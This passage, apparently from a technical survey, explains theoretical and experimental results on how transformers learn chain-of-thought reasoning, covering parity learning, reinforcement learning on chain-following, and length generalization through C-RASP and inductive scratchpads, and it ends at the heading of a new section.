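When a model is trained only on answers, the gradient contains almost no information about which input bits are relevant. With d = 128 input bits, of which k = 64 are relevant, there are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ possible sets of relevant bits, and on random inputs any two of them give the same answer exactly half the time. The gradient is therefore nearly identical whichever set is correct, and a tiny amount of noise hides the difference. An earlier proof showed that no method limited to a polynomial number of these noisy gradients can do noticeably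 better than guessing, and Kim and Suzuki extended this result to finite training sets. The proof assumes the worst possible noise and applies only to methods that learn from gradients averaged over the examples. It does not cover Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, which can find the relevant bits from a number of examples proportional to d.

Kim and Suzuki's model is a one-layer transformer. It produces each step by taking a weighted average of all earlier values and applying a fixed function to the result. It learns only the weights, called attention. If it puts half the weight on each of two bits, the average is 1 or −1 when they agree and 0 when they differ. The fixed function turns 1 and −1 into 1, and 0 into −1, which gives the product of the two bits.

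With teacher forcing, every step has its own correct value to match. For the first step, training has to find the right two of 128 bits, and there are only 8,128 possible pairs. The right pair gives the correct value on every example, while any other pair gives it on about half of them, so the difference is clear in the gradient. Kim and Suzuki prove that a single update is enough to learn any parity this way. They also prove that the model can learn from chains it generates itself, in a number of updates that grows only logarithmically. This requires using extra data to check the intermediate steps and blocking any step that builds on uninformative ones.

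The traces help partly because they contain more information. With k = 64, each example has 63 correct values instead of one, and together those values show how the task splits.

Once the model has learned the right positions, it gets every input right, whatever distribution the input comes from. A difference between training and test inputs can therefore cause errors only by preventing the model from learning those positions.

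### How informative inputs can spoil the steps

Yin, Banerjee and Singh (2025), in *Data Shifts Hurt CoT*, studied a shift that does this. They kept the tree and a very similar model but changed the training inputs. With probability ρ, all the bits of a training input are random. Otherwise, the relevant bits are all 1 or all −1, and only the irrelevant bits are random. Inputs of the second kind are called leaky here because they reveal which bits are relevant. The test inputs always have random bits, so ρ = 1 means no distribution shift.

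Leaky inputs make direct answering much easier because the relevant bits agree with one another unusually often, which distinguishes them from the rest. Yin and colleagues prove that for a fixed ρ strictly between 0 and 1, a one-layer transformer can learn parity from the answers alone in a single update. The transformer spreads its attention evenly over the relevant bits, and a fixed function (a cosine) turns their average into their product, so it doesn't need to distinguish one relevant bit from another.

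CoT training does have to make that distinction, because each step must combine two particular bits. Consider a step on the lowest level with the correct value x_m. At the start of training, when attention is equal everywhere, the part of the gradient that depends on x_m increases the attention on bit j in proportion to a score:

score(j) = the sum, over all earlier positions α, of the average of x_m · x_α · x_j

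A term in this sum is 1 if the product of bits α and j always equals x_m, and 0 if it does so half the time. On random inputs, only the right pair always matches, so each of the two true inputs scores 1 and every other bit scores 0. On leaky inputs, the product of any two relevant bits is 1, and so is x_m, so every pair of relevant bits matches. Averaging over both kinds of input gives a true input a score of 1 + (k − 1)(1 − ρ) and any other relevant bit a score of k(1 − ρ). The difference is exactly ρ. With k = 64 the scores are:

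| ρ | True input of the step | Other relevant bit | Irrelevant bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 16.75 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 32.5 | 32 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 64 | 64 | 1 |

As ρ falls, the relevant bits become easier to distinguish from the irrelevant ones, which direct answering needs, but the true inputs of each step become harder to distinguish from the other relevant bits. At ρ = 0, a step's true inputs receive the same gradient as the other relevant bits, and Yin and colleagues prove that CoT training then always fails.

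At ρ = 0, no training method, including gradient descent, could work out the intended pairing from the traces, however many there were. If the relevant bits are all equal, every product of two of them is 1, so every step and answer in the training traces is 1. A model that always writes 1 fits the data perfectly.

Intermediate values of ρ may be worse than Yin and colleagues suggest. They describe the effect as slower convergence, which seems right for the lowest level of the tree, where any positive gap can suffice with enough data. But the 33rd step for k = 64 has to multiply two of the 32 earlier products. By the same calculation, each of these two products scores 1 + 31(1 − ρ), while a single relevant bit, which is not an input of this step, scores 64(1 − ρ). The bit scores higher when 1 − ρ exceeds 1/33, so the first update favours the wrong positions if more than about 3% of inputs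 are leaky. With d = 128, the remaining terms in Yin and colleagues' condition for success lower this limit to about 1.3%.

Yin and colleagues conclude that CoT can do worse than direct answering on parity. This is a fair reading of their theorems, but the comparison somewhat favors direct answering, because its cosine has to fit the correct value of k in advance, while the function in the CoT model only multiplies two numbers.

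#### Wrong steps in the training traces

Yin and colleagues also considered traces with errors, in which some of the supposedly correct values have the wrong sign. If a share q of the values for a lowest-level step is wrong, the gap between true inputs and other relevant bits shrinks from ρ to ρ(1 − 2q). It disappears at q = 1/2. A training set of n examples contains (k − 1)n step values, and n/2 errors are enough to prevent learning if all of them fall on one step. The tolerance is therefore

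(n/2) / ((k − 1)n) = 1 / (2(k − 1))

For k = 64 this is 1/126, or about 0.8% of all the values.

That figure describes the worst case, such as a deliberate attack on one step. If the same number of errors were spread evenly over the 63 steps, each step would be right in 99.2% of examples and the gap would hardly change. Errors can also cancel, because training a step higher up only requires that the written value equal the product of its two written inputs, which remains true if the value and one input both have the wrong sign. So if a trace contains one mistake and the later steps are calculated correctly from it, the mistake damages only the step where it occurred, at least when ρ = 1.

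#### The experiment

To test the theory, Yin and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with d = 128 and k = 64 for 5,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They tried 35 conditions, combining five values of ρ from 0 to 1 with seven patterns of errors in the traces. Every condition used CoT training, so only the theorems support the claim that direct answering does better.

As predicted, the loss on random test inputs rose as ρ fell. Conditions without leaky inputs did better than all conditions with leaky inputs, except when 40% of the values in the first and second steps were wrong. In that case, the loss was high even at ρ = 1.

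This exception contradicts the theory, at least for a model of this size. Under the theorem, errors in 40% of a step's values should be harmless because they are fewer than half, and it shouldn't matter which steps contain them. In the experiment, both the number of errors and their location mattered. Yin and colleagues explain that the theorem holds only for sufficiently large d, which would have to be astronomical. The way errors coincided also mattered, as expected from the theory. Step 49 is the product of steps 33 and 34, so errors in these three steps can either cancel or add up. When 25% of the values were wrong at steps 33, 34 and 49, the loss was higher than with two other patterns of errors at the same steps.

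The 0.8% tolerance is thus a poor guide to how many errors a real training set can contain. It is too low for scattered errors, and the theorem behind it understates the harm from concentrated errors in a model of realistic size. The argument about ρ is more robust because it depends on the simple fact that leaky examples give the same step values whether the model combines the right bits or the wrong ones.

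### Learning steps from final answers alone

Unlike the training in the parity results, reinforcement learning on final answers doesn't require correct steps or a way to check them, so the model has to find useful steps by trial and error. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) worked out when this can succeed on a link-following task.

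Each example lists the links of two separate chains of n points, in any order, and then names a starting point. The answer is the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it receives a reward of 1 if that end is correct and 0 otherwise. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the task for all n by answering directly. A single layer is enough if the model first writes the points in between.

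Many strategies earn a high reward. The model can move forward along the right chain link by link, or it can wander back and forth along it for a long time before reaching the end. Both earn the same reward, but the theorems show that training favours the efficient strategy if the data are suitable.

Whether training data produce steps that transfer depends on the share of easy examples. Ran-Milo and colleagues define the s-simplicity mass of a training distribution as the probability that the starting point is at most s links from the end of its chain. If chains have 12 points and all 11 starting points are equally likely, the 4-simplicity mass is 4/11, or about 36%. If training uses only starting points within four links of the end, the mass is 1.

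The positive theorem assumes that the s-simplicity mass is some c > 0 for a fixed s. After a training time at most proportional to n²/(cε²), each step the model writes moves forward with probability at least 1 − ε, regardless of how far from the end the test problem starts. Because this guarantee covers only single steps, ε has to shrink like 1/n to keep the accuracy of whole chains steady as n grows, and the bound on training time then grows like n⁴. The theorem also requires that training contain no examples of intermediate difficulty. Ran-Milo and colleagues consider this requirement a by-product of their proof, since training succeeded with such examples in practice.

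The negative theorem covers training sets without easy examples. If every starting point is more than a fixed fraction of n from the end, training barely changes the model's behaviour for a time that grows exponentially with n.

#### Why easy examples are needed

Before training, the model sometimes moves forward, sometimes backward, and sometimes jumps to a distant point on either chain. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the expected reward is 1/2 whatever it did before. Suppose each step has a 20% chance of being a jump. The chance of avoiding a jump is 64% over two steps, about 1% over 20 steps, and about 1 in 70,000 over 50 steps. Almost every attempt at a hard example therefore includes a jump, so a slightly stronger tendency to move forward has practically no effect on the expected reward, and the gradient is close to zero.

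On easy examples, the same small improvement does affect the reward, so training can build on it. What the model learns from them also applies to hard examples, because the same three numbers determine every step: the attention on the link that starts at the current point, on the link that ends there, and on all other links. The points have random labels and the model starts without a preference for any of them, so training can't adjust these numbers only for points near the end. As Liang and colleagues put it, the model's next step can't depend on how much of the chain remains, except through the few links that touch the current point or an end.

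Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this with chains of 12 points. They trained a one-layer model on examples that needed at most four steps, and tested it on examples that needed up to 4, 8 or 11. The model solved every test example, always by moving forward one link at a time. The input always listed 22 links, so the harder examples required more steps but not a longer input. A model trained on the full range of 1 to 11 steps did slightly worse on the harder examples, getting 99.3% right and using the link-by-link method in 94.2% of cases.

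This experiment dropped most of the simplifications in the proof. The theorem assumes that the model is initially more likely to move forward than backward, but here the initial weights were so close to zero that all outputs were about equally likely.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations whose answers are 0 or 1. Its accuracy on the hardest problems was 96.2% after training on mixed difficulties but 52.9%, close to guessing, after training on only the hardest ones. In their experiments with language models, training on only very simple examples also failed.

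Easy inputs harm the steps in parity but help them here because they are easy in different ways. A leaky parity input gives the right value for a step even if the model combines the wrong bits, so training on it does not favor the right ones. When the starting point is two links from the end, chance can do little to obscure the effect of a wrong move. In both cases, training finds the right step only if the data make wrong steps measurably worse.

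### Facts that never occur together in training

Ordinary pretraining text has no designed trace for each problem and no reward. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, proposed that steps help on such data because the data are local, meaning that a document usually covers a few closely related things and other documents cover neighbouring ones. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia article on France names the capital, and the article on Paris describes its climate, but few texts connect France directly with an oceanic climate. Writing "the capital of France is Paris" first lets the model use two connections that are common in its training data.

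In mathematical terms, suppose that the model has seen A together with B, and B together with C, but never A with C. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) · P(B | A)

where the sum runs over all values of B. Both factors on the right describe neighbours, so the model can estimate them from its training data.

Prystawski and colleagues prove that this route is better for a chain of variables when training contains only pairs of neighbours. They consider the model q that minimizes

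R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q)

where H is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly q predicts data from a distribution. Here p is the distribution of the training data and u gives every possible sequence the same probability. The term with u pulls all the model's estimates towards uniform ones. For neighbours, the result is a compromise between the true probability and a uniform guess. For variables that never occur together, nothing pulls in the other direction, so the direct estimate is simply the uniform guess. Going through the variables in between gives a mixture of the true probability and the uniform guess, which is closer to the truth.

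For example, let A, B and C each be 0 or 1 equally often, and let neighbours agree 90% of the time. If A is 1, the true probability that C is 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, but the direct estimate is 0.5. If the pull towards uniform lowers the model's estimate for neighbours from 0.9 to 0.86, going through B gives 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.76. The benefit depends on how strongly the two variables are connected. Over ten links of the same kind, the true probability is only 0.55 and the step-by-step estimate is 0.52, so the direct estimate of 0.5 is only slightly worse.

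The theorem describes the best-fitting model, not the course of training. It also assumes much of its conclusion. The direct estimate is useless for unseen pairs because the theorem assumes a pull towards uniform guesses, but a real network might combine the two connections internally. Prystawski and colleagues report that in practice models tend to predict from how common each value of C is overall, regardless of A, which leaves the same kind of gap.

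Their experiments support the idea in more complicated networks of variables. The researchers generated ten networks with 100 variables each and trained transformers from scratch on a million samples from each network. In the local condition, each sample contained only variables from one neighbourhood, and neighbourhoods overlapped. For each network, they tested the models on 25 pairs of strongly related variables that never appeared together in training. Writing intermediate variables brought the estimates closer to the true probabilities, but only if the training data had this local structure. The models did about as well when they chose the intermediate variables themselves as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Models that used steps and trained on local data also needed much less training than models trained on data in which all variables appeared together.

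This is the clearest case here of a novel composition, and the steps transfer because each one connects variables that appeared together in training. The neighbourhoods have to overlap, because if no text mentions both France and Paris, training provides no step between them. The state must also be complete, meaning that the intermediate variables account for the entire connection between A and C.

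### What one-layer models and one-step training leave out

In both parity studies, attention depends only on position. If the model learns to combine bits 1 and 3 in its first step, it does so for every input and can't choose the bits based on the problem. A language model working out 7 × 26 has to make such choices, because its next operation depends on the numbers and words in front of it. The tree and the function that multiplies two bits are also given in advance. The theorems therefore cover one part of learning to reason, finding the right inputs for a known operation in a known plan. They don't cover new combinations of steps, because the model is tested on the same parity it trained on.

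More layers would make a difference too. The proof that parity is too hard to learn from answers alone covers deep networks, but the results about what networks learn from CoT training don't. A deep network can carry out several operations before it writes the next token, so it could learn a leaky parity problem in ways that one weighted average doesn't allow, with better or worse results.

The other large simplification is training in a single update from zero. Attention is still equal everywhere when the gradient is computed, so all the averages have simple values and the mathematics is manageable. Later updates start from a different position and might correct a bad first one, so Yin and colleagues' proof that training fails when their condition isn't met applies only to that one update. Their experiment suggests that longer training doesn't remove the harm at d = 128, but there is a reason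 to expect failure however long training lasts only when ρ = 0.

Ran-Milo and colleagues do follow training over time, but in an idealized form. Their proof assumes exact average gradients, a layer without the usual softmax (the function that turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1), and updates to the attention parameters only. A pretrained model can already perform many steps, some useful and some misleading, before fine-tuning or RLVR begins. None of these proofs describes how this starting point changes which training data are needed.

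## Proofs about problems longer than any in training

The harder problems that Ran-Milo and colleagues studied needed more steps but not a longer input. In many tasks the input also gets longer, and handling more text than in training causes additional difficulties.

### What changes when the text gets longer

A transformer gets the order of its tokens from position codes. In the simplest scheme, training adjusts a separate vector for each position. If no training text goes beyond position 50, the vector for position 51 keeps its random initial value. Researchers can avoid this by starting each training example at a random place in a longer window, so that every vector gets some training. But 50-token examples still contain no two tokens that are 80 apart, so the model gets no training in connecting tokens at that distance.

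Attention also spreads over more tokens as the text gets longer. A token with score a receives a weight proportional to e^a. If the one relevant token has a score of 5 and all the others have 0, it gets 84% of the weight among 30 tokens but only 33% among 300. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) avoid this in their proofs by multiplying every score by the logarithm of the text's length, which standard transformers don't do. With this scaling, a relevant token with a score of only 2 gets 97% of the weight among 30 tokens and 99.7% among 300, if the others still have 0.

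Finally, a longer text contains more items that the model can confuse. To copy "c a d b", the model can find the token it just wrote in the input and write the one that follows. This doesn't work for "a b a a b", because "a" occurs three times and isn't always followed by the same token. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, found that models trained to copy up to 40 different tokens could copy 50 perfectly, while models trained on strings of only two symbols failed on longer ones.

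### Programs that work at every length

A transformer with fixed weights and no position codes defines a function on texts of any length, so the weights that solve a task at length 20 might also solve it at length 200. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that this tends to happen if the task can be solved by a short program in RASP-L, a restricted programming language.

RASP-L is a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A program can apply a function to each token separately, or let each position collect values from earlier positions that meet a condition, as attention does. It can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L also limits how programs use numbers and positions. A program may compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it can't calculate where the middle of the text is.

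According to the conjecture, a transformer that has fully learned its training data is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions. One transformer must be able to solve the task at all lengths, a short RASP-L program must express the solution, and no shorter program can fit the training data but fail outside it. Counting, for example from 2 to 5, meets these conditions because the next number depends only on the last number and the end point. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly to twice that length, but not when all training sequences were the same length. Ordinary addition doesn't meet the conditions because the program would have to calculate which digits to add together. On sums five or more tokens longer than those in training, the models did no better than chance.

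The conjecture is hard to refute, because failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. Huang, Yang and colleagues therefore used C-RASP, a more precisely defined language based on counting. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare those counts, and combine the results with logical operations. In the version with position codes, it can also check a token at a fixed distance or use a repeating pattern of positions. Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s takes two counts and a comparison. Provably, no C-RASP program can compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s is even or odd.

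Their theorem concerns an idealized learner. For each n, the learner is given the correct output for every input up to length n/2. Among the transformers that reproduce all these outputs, it picks one of the simplest, measured by number of layers, numerical precision, size of the weights and amount of attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for every n above some length N₀, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n.

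The proof works because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some input length, and once training reaches that length, the learner discards it. The theorem gives no value for N₀. Real training also uses only a sample of inputs and may not find the simplest solution.

Even so, C-RASP predicts results well. Huang, Yang and colleagues tested models on 17 simple formal languages, training on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing on strings of 101 to 150. The models succeeded on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the four that provably have none.

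One way to show that a task has no C-RASP program is to split the text in two and measure how much information about the first part is needed to process the second. For a C-RASP program, this is at most C log N bits, where N is the length of the first part and C depends only on the program. For example, storing a count up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits. Copying N arbitrary bits requires all N, which exceeds C log N once N is large enough, so no C-RASP program can copy arbitrary strings.

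### Two traces for parity

A chain of thought can bring parity within reach of C-RASP, but only in a suitable format. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, compared two formats, in which E stands for even and O for odd. For the input 0010100 they are:

| Format | Trace | What the model needs for the next letter |
|---|---|---|
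| Parity after every bit | E E O O E E E | the last letter and one particular input bit |
| Parity only when it changes | E O E | the last letter and two counts |

At each step of the dense format, the model needs the current state and the next unread bit. The format looks safer than it is because it always repeats the state, so the model can read it from the last letter. But with n input bits and one marker before the trace, the next unread bit is always n tokens before the end of the text. A model trained on up to 30 bits has therefore never had to look 60 tokens back, as a 60-bit input requires. It can't find the bit by its content either, since all 0s look the same, as do all 1s.

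The communication argument shows that no C-RASP program can produce the dense trace. An input bit is 1 exactly when the parity changes, so anyone can reconstruct the whole input from the trace. Writing the trace is therefore as hard as copying an arbitrary string.

In the other format, the model writes E and then alternates between O and E until it has written one more letter than there are 1s in the input. It never has to find a particular bit. It needs only the number of 1s, which takes about 10 bits to represent for a 1,000-bit string.

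Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers from scratch on strings of up to 30 bits. Models using the format that records only changes stayed accurate on strings of up to 60 bits, while those using the dense format failed. These results come from the three best training runs for each format, chosen partly by their performance on longer strings, so they show what each format can achieve rather than how a typical run performs. The successful format probably has a limit too, because very long strings require the model to distinguish counts such as 5,000 and 5,001, and at some length its numerical precision won't be enough.

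A distant lookup is less of a problem if the target has a unique name. Zhou and colleagues put a different label before each bit, which turns the example into a0 b0 c1 d0 e1 f0 g0. The trace lists the label of each 1 and the parity so far, with + for even and − for odd: + c − e +. The model can find its place by looking for c or e, however far back the label is. All models trained on up to 40 bits solved strings of 50 perfectly, as did some trained on up to 30.

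An alternative is to restate the unread bits at every step, as in the full-state format that helped Liang and colleagues' model. This keeps the next bit close, but it requires copying a string with repeated symbols, which C-RASP can't do. So writing out the complete state is not enough for longer inputs if the model can't reliably copy it from one step to the next.

Adding a trace can even make an easy task harder. Models that directly named the most frequent symbol in a string generalized well to longer strings. When Zhou and colleagues had them write a trace first, the models did worse, because no short RASP-L program produces that trace.

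### What longer traces make possible

Without written steps, transformers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, gates that can take majority votes, and a size that grows polynomially with the input. With enough written steps, some set of weights can carry out any computation. Researchers often cite this as the reason CoT helps.

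Kraus and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears under the stricter requirement that the vocabulary be finite and a C-RASP program be able to write the trace. Any problem solved this way is in TC⁰, however long the trace is. The whole trace depends on the input only through C log N bits, which can take only polynomially many values, so a TC⁰ circuit can compute those bits and look up the final answer in a table.

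Tracking five objects through a long series of swaps is probably outside TC⁰. If it is, there are infinitely many training lengths at which the idealized learner fails on sufficiently longer problems.

The earlier paper *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that C-RASP with CoT can carry out any computation if the input alphabet has only one letter. This does not contradict the result above, because a one-letter alphabet allows only one input of each length, so the table needs a single entry. For arbitrary inputs, the paper's result requires an additional kind of position code, based on the distance between tokens.

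Kraus and colleagues remove the limit differently, by letting the vocabulary grow with the problem. Every memory cell gets its own label, which the model can use to find it. If the trace recorded the cell's values, the model would still have to find the latest one, which C-RASP can't do in general, so the trace records changes instead. If a cell starts at 0 and the trace records 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1, the cell has entered 1 twice and left it once, so it now contains 1. The model can work this out by counting the changes, without identifying which came last.

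With both devices, C-RASP-style programs can simulate any computer program, and for a given machine the trace's length is at most proportional to the running time plus the input length. Real models have finite vocabularies, but a finite supply of labels is enough because their context windows are also finite. For most real problems, however, it isn't clear what the cells and changes would be.

### Learning one step and repeating it

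Whether a trace extends to longer problems matters only if the model can learn the task. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) measure how hard a task is to learn by its globality degree. This is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the frequency of each token in the input, give noticeable information about the answer. "Noticeable" means that the information shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n as the input length n grows. They conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if this degree stays constant as inputs grow.

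For example, the input may list the links of a graph and ask whether two points are connected. In a random graph, points with many links are connected more often, so a few tokens help predict the answer. A transformer got over 80% of such questions right, apparently by using these hints instead of following the links. The cycle task removes such hints. Its graph is either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n points, and any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the degree is at least n. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for n = 7 and above within 100,000 training steps.

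The globality barrier is the claim that transformers can't efficiently learn tasks of high degree. Abbe and colleagues prove it for a variant with one or three rings, assuming a polynomial-size transformer with random initial weights and attention in both directions. The barrier remains if the model can write steps but training doesn't show it which steps to write. This fits Ran-Milo and colleagues' negative theorem for reinforcement learning without easy examples.

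Training on the right steps lowers a task's degree. If the trace follows the ring one link at a time, the degree of the cycle task falls to 3, and models learn the task easily. But a low degree doesn't guarantee success on longer problems. The parity of a whole string has the lowest possible degree, because the number of 1s determines it, yet it has no C-RASP program. In the cycle task, a model trained on paths of 6 links failed on paths of 12, although the graph had 24 points in both cases.

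Abbe and colleagues attribute this to the model using the whole earlier trace, including its length. Their remedy is the inductive scratchpad, a trace in which each state depends only on the question Q and the previous state:

s[i] = g(Q, s[i−1])

The model can't attend to older states, and the positions are renumbered as if the latest state came directly after the question, so the twelfth step looks just like the second. With this change, the model generalized from 6 links to 12. Models trained on parity with up to 30 bits reached 50 to 55 bits. On addition problems, one format extended from 10 digits to 18 and another from 4 to 26. Parity and addition questions themselves get longer, so these formats also needed random spaces or extra tokens in the input.

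An inductive scratchpad, like Liang and colleagues' theory, requires complete states. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies a similar idea to Sudoku by splitting the reasoning into segments. The segments stay about as long as in training while the total reasoning grows by orders of magnitude. The paper describes this as significantly simpler than true length generalisation, since the model never has to read a much longer text at once.

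### What gradient descent learns from short chains

The guarantees for C-RASP assume an idealized learner. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) instead prove that gradient descent can find steps that work on problems longer than those in training. In their task, a series of actions changes a state, and the trace records the state after each action. The model has one layer, with softmax attention and a feed-forward network, and uses no positional encoding. It trains on problems of a constant length.

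How far generalization to longer problems extends depends on the actions. On a dial with six positions, exactly one rotation takes position 2 to position 5. Among the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, 24 move the object in place 2 to place 5. With rearrangements, other actions that would have had the same effect act as distractors, and training leaves the model's attention less sharply focused on the right one. As the text grows, the attention that remains on other actions interferes more.

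For actions like the rotations, the trained model solves problems up to length d^c, where d is the longest length the setting allows and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c were 0.5 and d were 10,000, the model would solve problems of up to 100 steps. For the rearrangements, it solves problems only up to a constant multiple of the training length.

Self-training overcomes the second limit. At stage k, the model trains on traces of length 2^k that it wrote itself, and it can then solve problems of length 2^(k+1). Nobody has to supply solutions to the longer problems. Reaching length d takes a number of stages proportional to log d, so going from 2 steps to 1,024 takes nine doublings. The theorem builds on experimental work such as *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), in which models progressed gradually from easy to hard problems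 without being given correct answers to the hard ones.

Rearranging five objects is the kind of problem that, according to Kraus and colleagues, requires more than a finite vocabulary. This is compatible with the result from Huang, Wen and colleagues because they give individual steps their own identifiers, and the number of identifiers grows with the problem. The identifiers serve the same purpose as the labels for memory cells.

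Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, give the first bounds on how long training examples must be, which the earlier theorem left unknown. They prove that a transformer generalizes to longer inputs once its internal behaviour on short inputs can reproduce its behaviour on longer ones. More complex tasks require longer training examples to reach this point. They describe the bounds as qualitative estimates, so a developer can't yet use them to decide whether training on 50 steps is enough for problems that need 100.

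## Proofs about worked examples given in the prompt

In the results so far, models learn the steps in training. A user can also show the steps in the prompt, as Wei and colleagues did, and the model then has to infer the task from these worked examples, using what it learned in training. Several proofs address how many examples the model needs and which differences from the training data it can handle. They compare worked examples with plain examples, which contain only questions and answers.

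### Inferring the task from the examples

*Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the task as a hidden variable θ. One of its tasks is to double a country's telephone code. The worked example for the US gives the code, 1, and then the answer, 2. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correctly answered 162 for Japan, whose code is 81, but it failed when the examples gave only answers. Many tasks could give 2 for the US, and the written step shows that this one uses the telephone code.

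Suppose that every pretraining document consists of worked examples of a single task. If there are finitely many tasks, a perfectly trained model then answers a new question x according to

P(y | prompt) = Σ_θ P(y | x, θ) · P(θ | prompt)

This is an average of the answers y under every possible task, weighted by how probable the examples make each task. Statisticians call it Bayesian model averaging. For a real model, Hu and colleagues split the error into two parts:

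error ≤ A · e^{−λn} + pretraining error

The exponential term is the prompting error, which comes from uncertainty about the task and shrinks as the number of examples n grows. The factor A increases with the number of steps and the number of competing tasks, and it is larger for tasks that were rare in pretraining. The pretraining error measures how far the model is from the ideal average, and more examples don't remove it.

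The rate λ measures how easily a single worked example distinguishes the true task from any task with different answers. Each example multiplies the evidence for a wrong task by about e^{−λ} or less, so ten examples reduce the prompting error to 0.7% of A if λ = 0.5, but only to 37% if λ = 0.1. Written steps can raise λ but not lower it, since a worked example contains everything in the same example without steps.

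To test this, Hu and colleagues trained small transformers on random regression tasks. When the task was imitating a two-layer neural network, the logarithm of the error fell linearly with the number of examples up to about 20, then levelled off, as the split predicts. Showing the hidden layer's values as a step helped a lot, while showing the network's output weights, which leave the hard part of the task unsolved, helped only slightly.

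Worked examples have an advantage on average across tasks, but not on every task. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 problems that added or subtracted city names, where each name stood for the city's longitude. Each prompt included ten examples. Accuracy was 59.5% when the examples showed no steps and 81.5% when they showed full steps. When the steps instead contained true but irrelevant facts about the cities' populations, accuracy fell to 2.5%. An ideal learner that knew those facts were irrelevant would have ignored them. GPT-4 may have inferred a different task, because people rarely state populations before adding longitudes.

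#### When the question differs from the examples

The theory also covers questions drawn from a different distribution than the examples. Let κ be the largest ratio of a prompt's probability at test to its probability in pretraining on that task. If a topic makes up 1% of the questions in pretraining and 16% at test, κ is 16. The bound on the prompting error grows with the fourth root of κ, so it doubles, and about 1.4/λ additional examples offset the increase. The bound on the pretraining error grows sixteenfold. By Hu and colleagues' formula for a sufficient number of pretraining documents, offsetting that increase takes 16⁴, or about 65,000, times as many documents.

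So worked examples can identify which task the user means, but they help little with a kind of question that was rare in training. For a kind that never occurred, κ would be infinite. The proof excludes this case by assuming that every possible step has some minimum probability after any text. It also assumes that the task itself occurred in pretraining, so it does not cover novel compositions.

### Looking up each step in the examples

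*Training Nonlinear Transformers for Chain-of-Thought Inference* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer can learn to follow worked examples of tasks that were not in its training data. The model has one layer with softmax attention, which is the nonlinear part. As in the earlier proofs about gradient descent, training adjusts only the attention. Each training prompt contains worked examples of one task and the beginning of another problem of the same kind, and the model learns to predict the next step.

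Training first removes attention from parts of the examples that belong to other steps. It then concentrates attention on examples where the current step started from the same intermediate result. The model therefore works out step 2 of a new problem by finding examples with the same result after step 1 and copying the most common next step among them.

This procedure doesn't depend on any particular task, so it can carry over to new ones. In the proof, each symbol is a vector of length 1, and the symbols in a set are perpendicular to one another. Test tasks use different symbols from training tasks, and new rules connect them. The new vectors may point partly in new directions, but each needs a large enough component in the space that the training vectors span. If training used (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the test vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) is acceptable and (0, 0, 1) isn't.

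Taken literally, this condition seems too weak. The vectors (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.8, 0, −0.6) are perpendicular and both satisfy it, but their components in the training space point in the same direction. Attention that compares only those components gives the first vector a higher score with the second (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48) than with itself (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). The new symbols probably must also be distinguishable within the training space.

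The larger restriction is that the prompt must already contain what the model needs. Some share of the examples must start from the same symbol as the test question, apart from noise. Such a model could solve 7 × 26 only if the examples included the same intermediate results, so little of the task is new relative to the prompt, even though it is new relative to training.

#### Why plain examples can fail

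The worked examples may contain mistakes, as long as the right continuation of each step is more common than any wrong one. Li and colleagues show that enough examples then lead to a correct chain, while plain examples can fail however many there are. In their two-step illustration, with the symbols renamed A and B, the correct path from A is A → A → B. The examples that start from A take these paths:

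| Path in the examples | Share |
|---|---|
| A → A → B (correct) | 36% |
| A → A → A | 24% |
| A → B → A | 32% |
| A → B → B | 8% |

The correct answer is B, but 56% of the plain examples, which omit the steps, end in A, so adding more of them only reinforces the wrong answer. When the steps are shown, 60% of the examples go from A to A at step 1, and 60% of those then go to B. Following the majority at each step therefore gives B.

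The theorem gives a reason for prompts without steps to fail only when some of the examples contain mistakes. The comparison also uses a model trained only on prompts with steps, so a prompt without them is itself a distribution shift. A model trained on examples without steps might do better in other cases, but it would make the same error here if it followed the majority of the examples.

### When all steps follow one rule

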